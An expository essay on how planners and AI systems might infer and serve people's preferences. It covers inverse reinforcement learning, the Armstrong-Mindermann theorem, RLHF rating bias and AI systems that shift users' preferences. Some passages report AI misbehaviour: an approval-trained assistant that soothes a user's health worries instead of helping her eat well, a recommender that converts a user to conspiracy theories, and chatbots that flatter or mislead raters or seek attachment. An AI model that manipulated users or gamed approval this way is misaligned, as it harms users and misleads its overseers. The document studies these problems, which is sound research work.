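Grüne-Yanoff thinks people do make mistakes, and that planners can help without steering them toward a particular option. He and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig call such measures boosts. A boost improves people's competence through skills, knowledge, decision tools or changes to their surroundings. One boost teaches people to turn relative risks into frequencies. Someone who hears that a drug doubles the risk of a blood clot can then ask whether that means 2 people in 10,000 instead of 1, or 200 instead of 100. Others teach self-control techniques. A boost works only if people cooperate, and they decide when to use what they have learned, so the planner doesn't need to know what they want.

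Whitman and Rizzo like most of this, though they want to know who would provide the training and whether anyone would have to take it. They don't accept Grüne-Yanoff's view that boosts are paternalistic because they correct people's errors for their own benefit. They argue that such a broad definition would make giving someone directions paternalistic too.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as competence. People's understanding of risks can be checked against a right answer. But Grüne-Yanoff also holds that people need complete and consistent preferences over the relevant options to get the outcome that best fits their own evaluations. If competence requires this, training will not make Joe competent unless he can rank cake and fruit, and he may have no basis for doing so. Training can also change behavior without improving decisions, as the lessons on compound interest did.

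A welfare standard based on opportunity may still need to include competence. In *Taking psychology seriously*, Malte Dold and Rizzo call Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because people also need to feel able to direct their own lives. Sugden agrees that this feeling contributes to well-being, but treats it like health, as something people can pursue with the options they have, for example by choosing a more interesting job over a better-paid one. He concedes that he had not considered how one person's options might directly affect another person's sense of agency. For instance, a new hypermarket might change its customers' tastes, which might then spread to neighbors who never shop there.

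### Norms for an AI system's role

Designers of AI systems also have to decide what to aim at when people's preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. On their view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what the user wants, lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. When the user's options can't be compared, it helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.

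Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this. When developers train a chatbot on human ratings, they usually ask the raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the raters would want for themselves. So the ratings are evidence about a standard of good assistance, though many researchers describe them as human preferences.

The main rival is a single AI system that serves everyone by maximizing

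U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ the weight that person gets. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this formula, but only if everyone's preferences are consistent and complete enough to give them a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that utility theory alone can't justify comparisons between people, that the calculation would be intractable, and that no developer able to build such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. Negotiated standards require less, because people can agree on how an assistant should behave while disagreeing about what makes a life go well.

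They may not agree even on that. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each party run its own. Otherwise they hope for agreement on minimal safety standards, and suggest that systems could sometimes follow norms people would hypothetically agree to. This last suggestion is open to an objection Sugden makes to John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people agree on principles without knowing their own place in society. Sugden objects that these imaginary people stand in the same relation to real people as the inner rational agent does. If what people would agree to depends on how someone presents the question, a hypothetical agreement gives the designer little guidance.

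Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, supports standards for particular roles. In a hospital, nurses may emphasize holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis, and pooling their preferences could hide this difference. But actual negotiation can be unfair. Li warns that asking communities to work out their own norms could worsen existing inequalities, because some communities are much better equipped to organize such discussions than others.

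### A worker who saves little

Suppose Ruth is 30 and pays 2 percent of her salary into her employer's pension plan. She understands the plan, and would have stayed at 6 percent if her employer had enrolled her at that rate. In a survey of behavioral public economics, Bernheim and Taubinsky examine policies that include default contributions, compulsory saving, opportunities to commit oneself, and financial education. The table applies each standard to three of these policies, assuming the plan's terms stay the same.

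| Standard | Automatic enrollment at 6 percent, with a right to change | Compulsory saving at 6 percent | A lock on withdrawals that Ruth requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | No difference: she has the same options | Worse: she loses the lower rates | No value, unless Sugden amends the criterion |
| Measured well-being | Better if she feels better over her life | Better if she feels better over her life | Better if she feels better over her life |
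| Inclusive rationality | No proven mistake to correct | Unjustified coercion | Acceptable: she imposes it on herself |
| Competence | Doesn't help her choose | Doesn't help her choose | A useful tool for self-control |
| Role-based norms, if an AI system runs the plan | Acceptable if the people affected agree to it | Acceptable if the people affected agree to it | Part of the service, if the agreed role includes it |

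The standards differ most clearly on compulsory saving. If years of comfort in retirement outweighed what Ruth gave up earlier, a planner who measures well-being would favor compulsory saving despite her objections. But nobody can yet measure how Ruth will feel at 75, so the planner would have to rely on evidence from people who are 75 now, whose working lives were different.

Financial education produces another disagreement. Suppose Ruth takes a good course and still saves 2 percent. The course may have succeeded by the standard of competence. Whitman and Rizzo would add that Ruth may have reasons the planner can't see, such as a plan to leave before the employer's contributions become hers. A planner who measures well-being might call the course a failure.

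If Ruth asks an AI assistant for advice, it could explain what each rate would cost her now and what it would probably buy later, without recommending one. But her employer still has to choose a default. The standards of opportunity and competence can't settle that choice, because Ruth would have the same options and skills under either default. Measured well-being or negotiated norms could settle it. If workers and employers had agreed on an opt-in plan but the well-being data favored automatic enrollment, the planner would have to decide whether to follow the agreement or the data.

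## What an AI system can learn about preferences from behavior

An AI system that ran Ruth's pension plan could have far more information about her than her employer does. It might have records of everything she buys and of what millions of similar people bought. But a theorem about machine learning shows that even this much data isn't enough to work out what people want without first assuming something about how they make mistakes.

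### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, programmers give a computer program a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. By trial and error, the program learns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that aims to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function for chess is easy to write (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has a formula for how well a table has been cleaned. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function from a policy, or what someone wants from what they do. Rawat and Rust show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that economists had independently developed almost the same mathematics to infer preferences from sequences of choices.

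Most of these methods assume that people choose well apart from random noise. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward, now and later, that a person can expect after taking action a in situation s. The usual formula for the probability of choosing a is

P(a | s) = exp(λQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(λQ(s, b)),

where the sum covers every available action b. If λ is 0 the person chooses at random, and if λ is very large they almost always choose the best action. Suppose someone spends all their pay on 99 paydays out of 100 and saves on the other. Then λ[Q(spend) − Q(save)] = ln 99, or about 4.6, so the method concludes that this person is better off spending.

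The assumption that mistakes are random noise works well enough for drivers, who sometimes miss a turn. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But the assumption is a poor fit for someone who means to save and fails every month, because the formula treats each failure as more evidence that they don't want to save.

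### A citizen who never saves

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an AI system could learn without assuming how people make mistakes. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which represents what the person wants. The planning algorithm p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's reasoning, biases and limitations. If π is the person's actual policy, then p(R) = π. The AI system observes π and has to infer both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has two parts:

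- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planning algorithm p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planning algorithm p that can produce π at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the algorithm that ignores R and always produces π. The second part is true by definition, since p can produce π only if it does so for some R. So a person's behavior doesn't rule out anything they might want, and it rules out very few ways they might be deciding.

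Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any behavior perfectly. The table applies them to Oscar, a hypothetical citizen who never saves, and shows what an AI system would do for him if it accepted each one.

| Reading | Oscar's reward function | How Oscar decides | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants exactly this | 1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave him alone |
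| He wants the opposite and always fails | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Get him to do something else, such as save |
| He wants nothing | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards | Nothing makes any difference to him |

Most people who know Oscar would say he wants a comfortable old age but gives in to temptation. They may well be right, but that reading doesn't fit his behavior any better than the three in the table.

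### Simple explanations

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd readings:

1. Applying p to R produces Oscar's policy, so any program that describes a fitting pair needs only a short addition to describe the policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
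2. Each reading in the table needs only a short addition to a program for the policy, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever Oscar does."
3. So the readings in the table are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

The sensible reading is probably more complex, because it has to specify how strong each of Oscar's biases is in each situation. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible reading is more complex. They can't prove it without a formal definition of a sensible reading, and finding one would solve most of the problem.

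Another result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the sensible reading, and have the planning algorithm reverse the signs again before it does anything else, the new pair produces the same behavior and is only slightly longer to describe. In this reading, Oscar wants a miserable old age but mistakenly plans as if he wanted to avoid one. We can't use simplicity to distinguish the two readings, although they would lead an AI system to opposite policies.

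These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a short program. They could fail in a language invented to express the sensible reading as a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the conclusion. Requiring p and R to be about equally complex would exclude the three readings in the table, but not mixtures in which Oscar wants nothing in some situations and wants to do exactly what he does in others.

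### What is at stake for Oscar

If R is what Oscar really wants, the regret of an AI system's policy is the difference between the most reward that any policy could have brought him and the reward that this policy brings. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues: for any policy α,

max over R of Regret(α, R) ≥ ½ · max over α′ and R of Regret(α′, R).

The right-hand side is half the greatest regret that any policy could cause under any reward function. So whatever policy the AI system follows, Oscar might have preferences under which that policy causes at least half of this maximum regret.

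To see where the half comes from, suppose the system must either enroll Oscar in a pension plan or keep him out. One option is worth 1 to him and the other −1, but the system has no information about which. A wrong choice has a regret of 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1, half the maximum, whichever option he prefers, and no other method can guarantee less.

This is a worst case that allows for reward functions hardly anybody has, such as a love of poverty. An AI system that could exclude these would do much better, but Oscar's behavior alone gives it no grounds to do so.

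### Why more data doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI system already knows Oscar's whole policy, including what he would do in situations he will never face, so it can learn nothing more by watching him. Better reasoning doesn't help either, because all the readings make the same predictions. Benkert and Netzer's planner could sometimes learn more by changing the frame, but only because they assumed it knew how frames distort choices.

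Asking Oscar what he wants doesn't solve the problem, because his answer is also behavior. If he says he would like to save, the AI system can conclude that he does only by assuming that he is sincere and knows what he wants. Under the interpretation that he wants the opposite of everything he does, he didn't want to say it either. Most people would rightly find it perverse to doubt him on these grounds, but their confidence comes from what they already believe about human beings.

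Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. They call the assumptions an AI system would need "normative" because these concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior.

### Where the assumptions could come from

People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. If developers built these assumptions into an AI system, it could probably discard all three readings in the table. But the psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational response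 to the Allais paradox, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An AI system that relies on shared judgments of error may therefore be able to tell that Oscar doesn't long for poverty, but not whether Joe should have the cake.

Knowledge of how people's minds work could also narrow the possibilities. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet that Bob has made with great confidence. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These wants are exactly opposed, but her call fits both. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects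 to win or to lose. This works only if the reader knows what the variables in the code stand for, and nobody has equivalent labels for a human brain.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting data on how people behave in tasks where researchers already know what they want, and using it to learn how wants and behavior are related. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which economists could use the direction of serves to estimate what servers believe about their chances, because a server wants to win the game. Researchers could similarly have Oscar play a savings game with a prize for finishing with the most money. But they would have to assume that he cares about the prize, and that he makes the same mistakes in the game as he does with his own money.

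### How much the usual assumptions reveal

Suppose the formula for noisy choice is correct, and the AI system knows λ and how Oscar discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which reward functions would still fit unlimited data. There are infinitely many, but they all rank every possible policy in the same order as long as Oscar's environment stays the same, so the system could learn that ranking. If Oscar were perfectly rational, the system would usually learn only which policies are best for him, not how he ranks the rest, because he would never show how much he minds a worse option by occasionally choosing it.

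The remaining ambiguity matters when circumstances change. Suppose Ruth saves some money and spends it on a holiday. In one reading, she values the holiday at 10 and everything else at 0. In another, she values the act of saving at 10 and the holiday at 0, and would feel a loss of 10 if she wasted the money. If she doesn't discount the future, the total for every course of action is the same in both readings:

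| What Ruth does | She values the holiday | She values saving |
|---|---|---|
| Saves, then takes the holiday | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Saves, then wastes the money | 0 + 0 = 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Doesn't save | 0 | 0 |

If a new savings fund lost every deposit before anyone could withdraw it, an AI system that had settled on the second reading would recommend the fund anyway, because it would still value the act of saving at 10. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem, which holds however rich the data are. The right observations can reduce this ambiguity, though, unlike the problem of the unknown planning algorithm. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that seeing a person act in two sufficiently different environments can identify their rewards up to a constant.

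Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the value of one action in each situation. For example, in a study of serialized fiction readers, researchers set the value of stopping at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the behavior perfectly even though its estimated rewards and its predictions about new policies are wrong.

### The cost of a wrong assumption

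Skalse and Abate show that getting λ wrong is harmless, because it only stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards and doesn't change their order. But if the AI system is even slightly wrong about how Oscar discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, it can't guarantee an error smaller than half of the largest possible on Skalse and Abate's scale.

Such a small mistake can matter so much because large rewards and penalties may cancel almost exactly. A reward function might include a bonus of 1,000,000 next year that comes with a penalty of 950,000 today. If a person values next year's rewards at 95 percent of today's, the two cancel and don't affect behavior. At 96 percent, they leave a gain of 10,000, which could outweigh everything else the person wants. Real people presumably don't have reward functions like this, but an AI system that excluded such functions would be making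 another assumption. Skalse and Abate's result is about what a method can guarantee, and typical errors may be much smaller. The two researchers cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human bias caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

Even a perfect model of a bias may not be enough to correct it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who give a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). In their example, a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 at the next step, and the benefits are worth 30 at the step after that. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at

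−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so it seems worthwhile. After joining, they value the rest of it at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home. A resolute person joins and exercises anyway. A naive person joins and goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins.

Someone who never joins may therefore be a sophisticated person who would gain 30 from exercise, or someone who would gain only 10. If a planner removed the discounting, membership would be worth 13 to the first and −7 to the second. Noisy choices reveal more than this single decision, because they show how often a person is tempted to do otherwise. But Skalse and Abate prove that in almost any environment, whatever a person wants, some other reward function would produce the same behavior yet call for a different plan once the planner replaced the person's discounting with a steady rate. The only exception is a steady rate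 that matches the person's own discount for the first step. Economists who set present bias aside make this kind of correction, so they need evidence beyond people's choices.

A planner may also correct a bias that isn't there. Psychologists often describe learning with a model in which people adjust their expectations after each outcome. When they fit this model to experimental data, people seem to learn more from good news than from bad. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted the same model to data from a simulated agent that updated its beliefs by Bayesian inference, the standard rule for learning from evidence, and found the same bias. People may still have this bias, but much of the evidence for it could be an artifact of the model.

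### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that an AI system powerful enough to shape humanity's future should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish to be, wherever those wishes agree. He called these shared wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. For example, a man picks box A because he hopes to find a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated volition is to have box B. Bernheim would agree, since the man makes the same kind of mistake as someone who picks a box that holds the wrong fruit.

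Yudkowsky's proposal is preference purification on a larger scale. Thaler and Sunstein's planner asks what a worker would choose in a single decision, such as whether to join a pension plan, if the worker made no errors. Yudkowsky's AI system would also extrapolate how people's values would develop as they learned and matured, and it would do this for everyone.

To extrapolate what Oscar wants, the system would have to keep his reward function and replace his planning algorithm with a better one. A wiser Oscar would still never save if he wants exactly what he does, but would do something else if he wants the opposite. Yudkowsky imagined a system with detailed knowledge of people's minds, so a theorem about behavior doesn't refute his proposal. But the system would still have to decide which parts of a mind are wants and which are errors, as the reader of Alice's code does. Armstrong and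 Mindermann describe similar philosophical proposals as underdefined and disputed, including John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together.

Another difficulty is that a wiser Oscar, like SuperReasoner, may still have no reason to rank some options, and what he comes to value may depend on what he learns first. Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement partly answers this, because the system would refrain from acting where extrapolated wishes conflict. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion similarly gives no ranking where a person's choices conflict. This caution has the same drawback in both cases, since a system that acts only on agreement may have little to offer on the questions that divide people most.

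### Noise or information

Developers face a smaller version of this problem when they train chatbots on human ratings. In the usual method, raters compare two answers, and developers fit a reward function to their choices. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this method assumes the ratings reflect a true reward function, apart from noise.

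Developers can correct for bias by changing λ, the assumed rationality of the raters. If they set it near zero for a comparison, the rater's choice has almost no influence on the result. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier methods that use one value for all the feedback or adjust it to the difficulty of the task, and proposes letting it depend on the particular answers the rater is comparing. Suppose raters tend to prefer longer answers. Giving these comparisons less weight removes an error if the raters are mistaking length for accuracy, but it removes information about their preferences if they find the extra detail useful.

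Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers should make such corrections at all. A correction presupposes that raters have "true" values which a bias obscures, and they ask whether these values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether a correction might discard valuable information, and whether developers could abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback. They leave these questions open, but cite a study in which people became indecisive when asked for moral judgments about who should receive a donated kidney. A developer could treat the indecision as noise and estimate an underlying preference. But a person who can't decide between two patients may have fully understood the choice, and a system trained on the estimate would treat one patient's claim as stronger even though the person hadn't judged it to be.

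If a factual claim swayed a rater, developers can check whether it is true, just as a planner can check the price of electricity. There may be no fact to check for a preference about tone, detail or the allocation of kidneys, and developers who correct such a preference are relying on their own view of what the rater should prefer.

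## When steering people changes what they want

The methods so far assume that what people want does not depend on the planner. But an AI system that talks with someone every day may change what that person wants, much as the default changed which health plan Mary liked. If steering people toward an option also makes them prefer it, they will approve afterward of whichever option the planner picked, so their approval is not evidence that the planner picked well.

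The problem is worse if the planner aims at approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. Its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health achieves this better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

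### Preferences that an AI system can change

In most of the models in the previous section, each person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. If the situation is s, the person is in state θ and the AI system takes action a, then

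T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

is the probability that the next situation will be s′ and the person's next state will be θ′. The system's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone in state θ would give this step. People can also score steps that happen while they are in a different state, as they do when they look back on their youth. Designers therefore have to decide which state's scores the system should add up. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the scores of every state the person could reach.

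Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and each day a video site can either show him some or not. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next day, and if it doesn't, he goes back to disliking them. The original Bob gives a score of 10 to a day without conspiracy theories and −100 to a day with them. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 to a day without them and 100 to a day with them. The table shows the totals if the site never or always shows him conspiracy theories.

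| Preferences used | Never, 2 days | Always, 2 days | Never, 3 days | Always, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Current | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

The site should leave Bob alone if we go by his initial preferences, but convert him if we go by his final ones, because he will be glad afterwards that it did. If we go by his current preferences on each day, the first day of conspiracy theories counts as −100 and each later day as 100, so converting him is a mistake over two days but worthwhile over three.

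The totals for current and final preferences assume that one Bob's scores are comparable with the other's. Economists have made similar assumptions for decades. Carroll and colleagues report that Harsanyi, who studied welfare under changing tastes in 1953, based welfare on what people say they prefer and had to assume that their utility before and after a change is comparable. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker took a similar approach in 1971. Jon Elster discussed its limits in 1979, including the risk of paternalism and the difficulty of deciding which perspective should count. He later wrote about adaptive preferences, which change without the person intending it, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour.

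Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the site to follow the original Bob's preferences but the trainer to follow the energized Diana's, and no rule based only on the numbers can do both. A fuller description could include whatever makes the cases different, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system that has to deal with many kinds of influence.

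### Eight rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing a policy. The table shows the results for Bob, over three days or more, and for Derek, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He will pursue it only if his AI assistant encourages him, and he will dislike being a poet once he becomes one.

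| Rule | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Those he has at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | Those he has at the end | Convert him | Encourage him until just before the end |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
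| Constrained | Current ones, if the system doesn't alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged | A set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Every rule that protects Bob also leaves Diana on the couch, except the privileged rule. Designers can get both cases right under that rule, but only by deciding for themselves which version of each person to trust.

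An assistant that goes by initial preferences can still have an incentive to change people. It would talk Derek into a life he will dislike, because he would approve of that life before trying it. Going by initial preferences can also lock people into the views they started with. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the site would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind.

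Making the system less farsighted isn't a reliable remedy either. It protects Bob, because converting him yields a reward only after two days. But clickbait attracts users immediately and erodes their trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead would use clickbait that a more farsighted one might avoid.

The last rule is the most cautious. A policy π passes only if, for every state θ the person could reach,

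EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction),

where EU_θ is the expected total of the scores given in that state. Among the policies that pass, designers choose one that they can't improve for any state without making it worse for another. This gives a veto to every person Bob could become, including one who exists only because of manipulation. For Bob, Diana and Derek, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. It may also be unclear what doing nothing means. Researchers who study social media have compared recommender systems with a chronological feed, with random recommendations and with no platform at all.

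Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these rules without having chosen them. Training a recommender system to maximize clicks over time is roughly equivalent to going by current preferences. Training a chatbot on ratings people give after reading its answers is closer to going by final preferences, so it can reward the chatbot for flattering or misleading the raters.

### Constructive Alignment

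Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing people's preferences, so people should govern how the systems do it. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They also argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so that what people want depends on what their tools make easy, and even on how someone asks them what they want.

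Their model therefore keeps track of a person's beliefs separately from the layered preferences. It also separates what the AI system does from how the interaction presents information and asks for input, which designers and institutions control. The system tries to maximize an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers, for instance by serving immediate wants at the expense of values.
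- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, the person shouldn't strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that affect the person's preferences shouldn't get worse.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

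This addition is useful because it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Converting Bob presumably violates epistemic integrity, since he comes to believe falsehoods, while Diana can learn to enjoy exercise without any false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues' examples can't show this difference because they combine beliefs and preferences in a single state. Reflective endorsement would also count against turning Derek into a poet.

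But Kanwal and Tran measure reflective endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end, so a system could satisfy it by changing those preferences. Bounded influence is supposed to limit this. It requires

Σ d(θₜ under the system, θₜ under the baseline) ≤ B,

where the sum covers every period t, d measures how far apart the expected preferences are, and B is the total influence allowed. There is a separate limit on how far apart they can be in any one period. A lasting change counts again in every period, so a lesson that changes someone's preferences for 100 days uses up 100 times as much of B as an equally large change that fades after one. A strict limit could therefore rule out good teaching while allowing brief manipulation. Kanwal and Tran can avoid this by choosing a different baseline. They suggest, for example, that designers might compare an educational system with a human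 tutor.

Somebody has to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the limits. Kanwal and Tran call these normative commitments and leave them open. If the company running the system chooses, it sets the limits on its own influence. Carroll and colleagues warn that companies' incentives will often conflict with users' well-being. If users choose, the system may already have shaped the preferences behind their choice. They could choose before they start using it, but then their initial preferences would bind them later. A public authority would avoid both problems, but it would be deciding how citizens' values may develop.

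### What experiments have found

In several recent experiments, a few weeks with an AI assistant changed what people said they wanted. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot. Participants used it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that the versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Afterward, users of the relationship-seeking versions expressed 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship, on a 100-point scale, than users of the relationship-avoiding ones. In a separate experiment, a single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

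Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones at the first session, but the gap was 4 points by the twentieth. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Developers who rely on first impressions would overestimate how much people will like such a chatbot and might not notice that it is increasing demand for itself.

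Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a 28-day trial with OpenAI in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among the 981 people in the final sample, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent (people could choose both). The researchers assigned topics at random. Interest in talking to an AI rose by about 12 points among people assigned personal topics and 10 points among those who could discuss anything, but fell by 1 point among those assigned impersonal topics. This suggests that the content of the conversations mattered, not just daily use. However, 2,539 people had enrolled, and those who kept up the daily conversations may not have been typical.

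*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans that compared a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to affirm whatever users think, with a neutral one. People generally preferred advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group. That group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a separate study, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 55 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A planner who went by that choice would have picked the kind of chatbot that left people less satisfied with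 their social lives.

These effects are modest, and they concern what people said they wanted after a few weeks. Researchers could learn more from behavior over a longer period, but lasting changes in behavior don't prove that tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform had lasting effects on engagement. The evidence suggests that the recommender algorithm learned from what users did during the campaign and then changed what it showed them. The lasting effects could therefore have occurred without any change in users' tastes.

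### Telling learning from manipulation

People often want their preferences to change, which is one reason they take courses or see therapists. A planner therefore needs a test that allows this kind of change and rules out Bob's conversion.

Requiring advance consent would protect Bob, but it would let the assistant turn Derek into a poet, because he wants to be one. It would also rule out nudging Diana unless she had agreed to it while she had energy. Consent is a better guide when people can foresee what they will be like afterward. They often can't, and some changes seem worthwhile only to people who have already been through them.

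Approval afterward has the opposite weakness. Carroll and colleagues report that Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul consider a nudge legitimate if people judge afterward that it made them better off. Bob's conversion could pass this test. In 2022, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. This protects Bob, who would object beforehand, and Derek, who would object later. It may still allow the trainer to nudge Diana, because Pettigrew asks for people's overall judgment, which can give weight to what they value at other times. Like Thaler and Sunstein's criterion, Pettigrew's can't settle Mary's case.

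A planner could also ask for approval again after full disclosure. It could tell users of a relationship-seeking chatbot that the developers had made the chatbot seek a relationship, that this tends to increase people's interest in AI companionship, and that a month of use didn't improve their health. If they then lost interest, their earlier approval would have depended on not knowing these facts. If they still wanted the chatbot, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might have an informed taste for its company or might have become too attached to give it up. Disclosure might not work on Bob, since a conspiracy theorist could take it as further evidence of a conspiracy.

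It also helps to know why the preference changed. In laboratory experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Afterward, 70 percent of those who talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 46 percent of those who talked to a stranger. Talking to an AI had this effect even on people who had asked for a human, and they found it more supportive than they had expected. If they had underestimated it, they learned something true, and their new preference seems legitimate. The change Kirk and colleagues found looks less like learning, because the chatbot's appeal faded while people's interest in AI companionship grew. But even at the end, users found the relationship-seeking versions slightly more engaging than the others, so their interest had some basis in experience.

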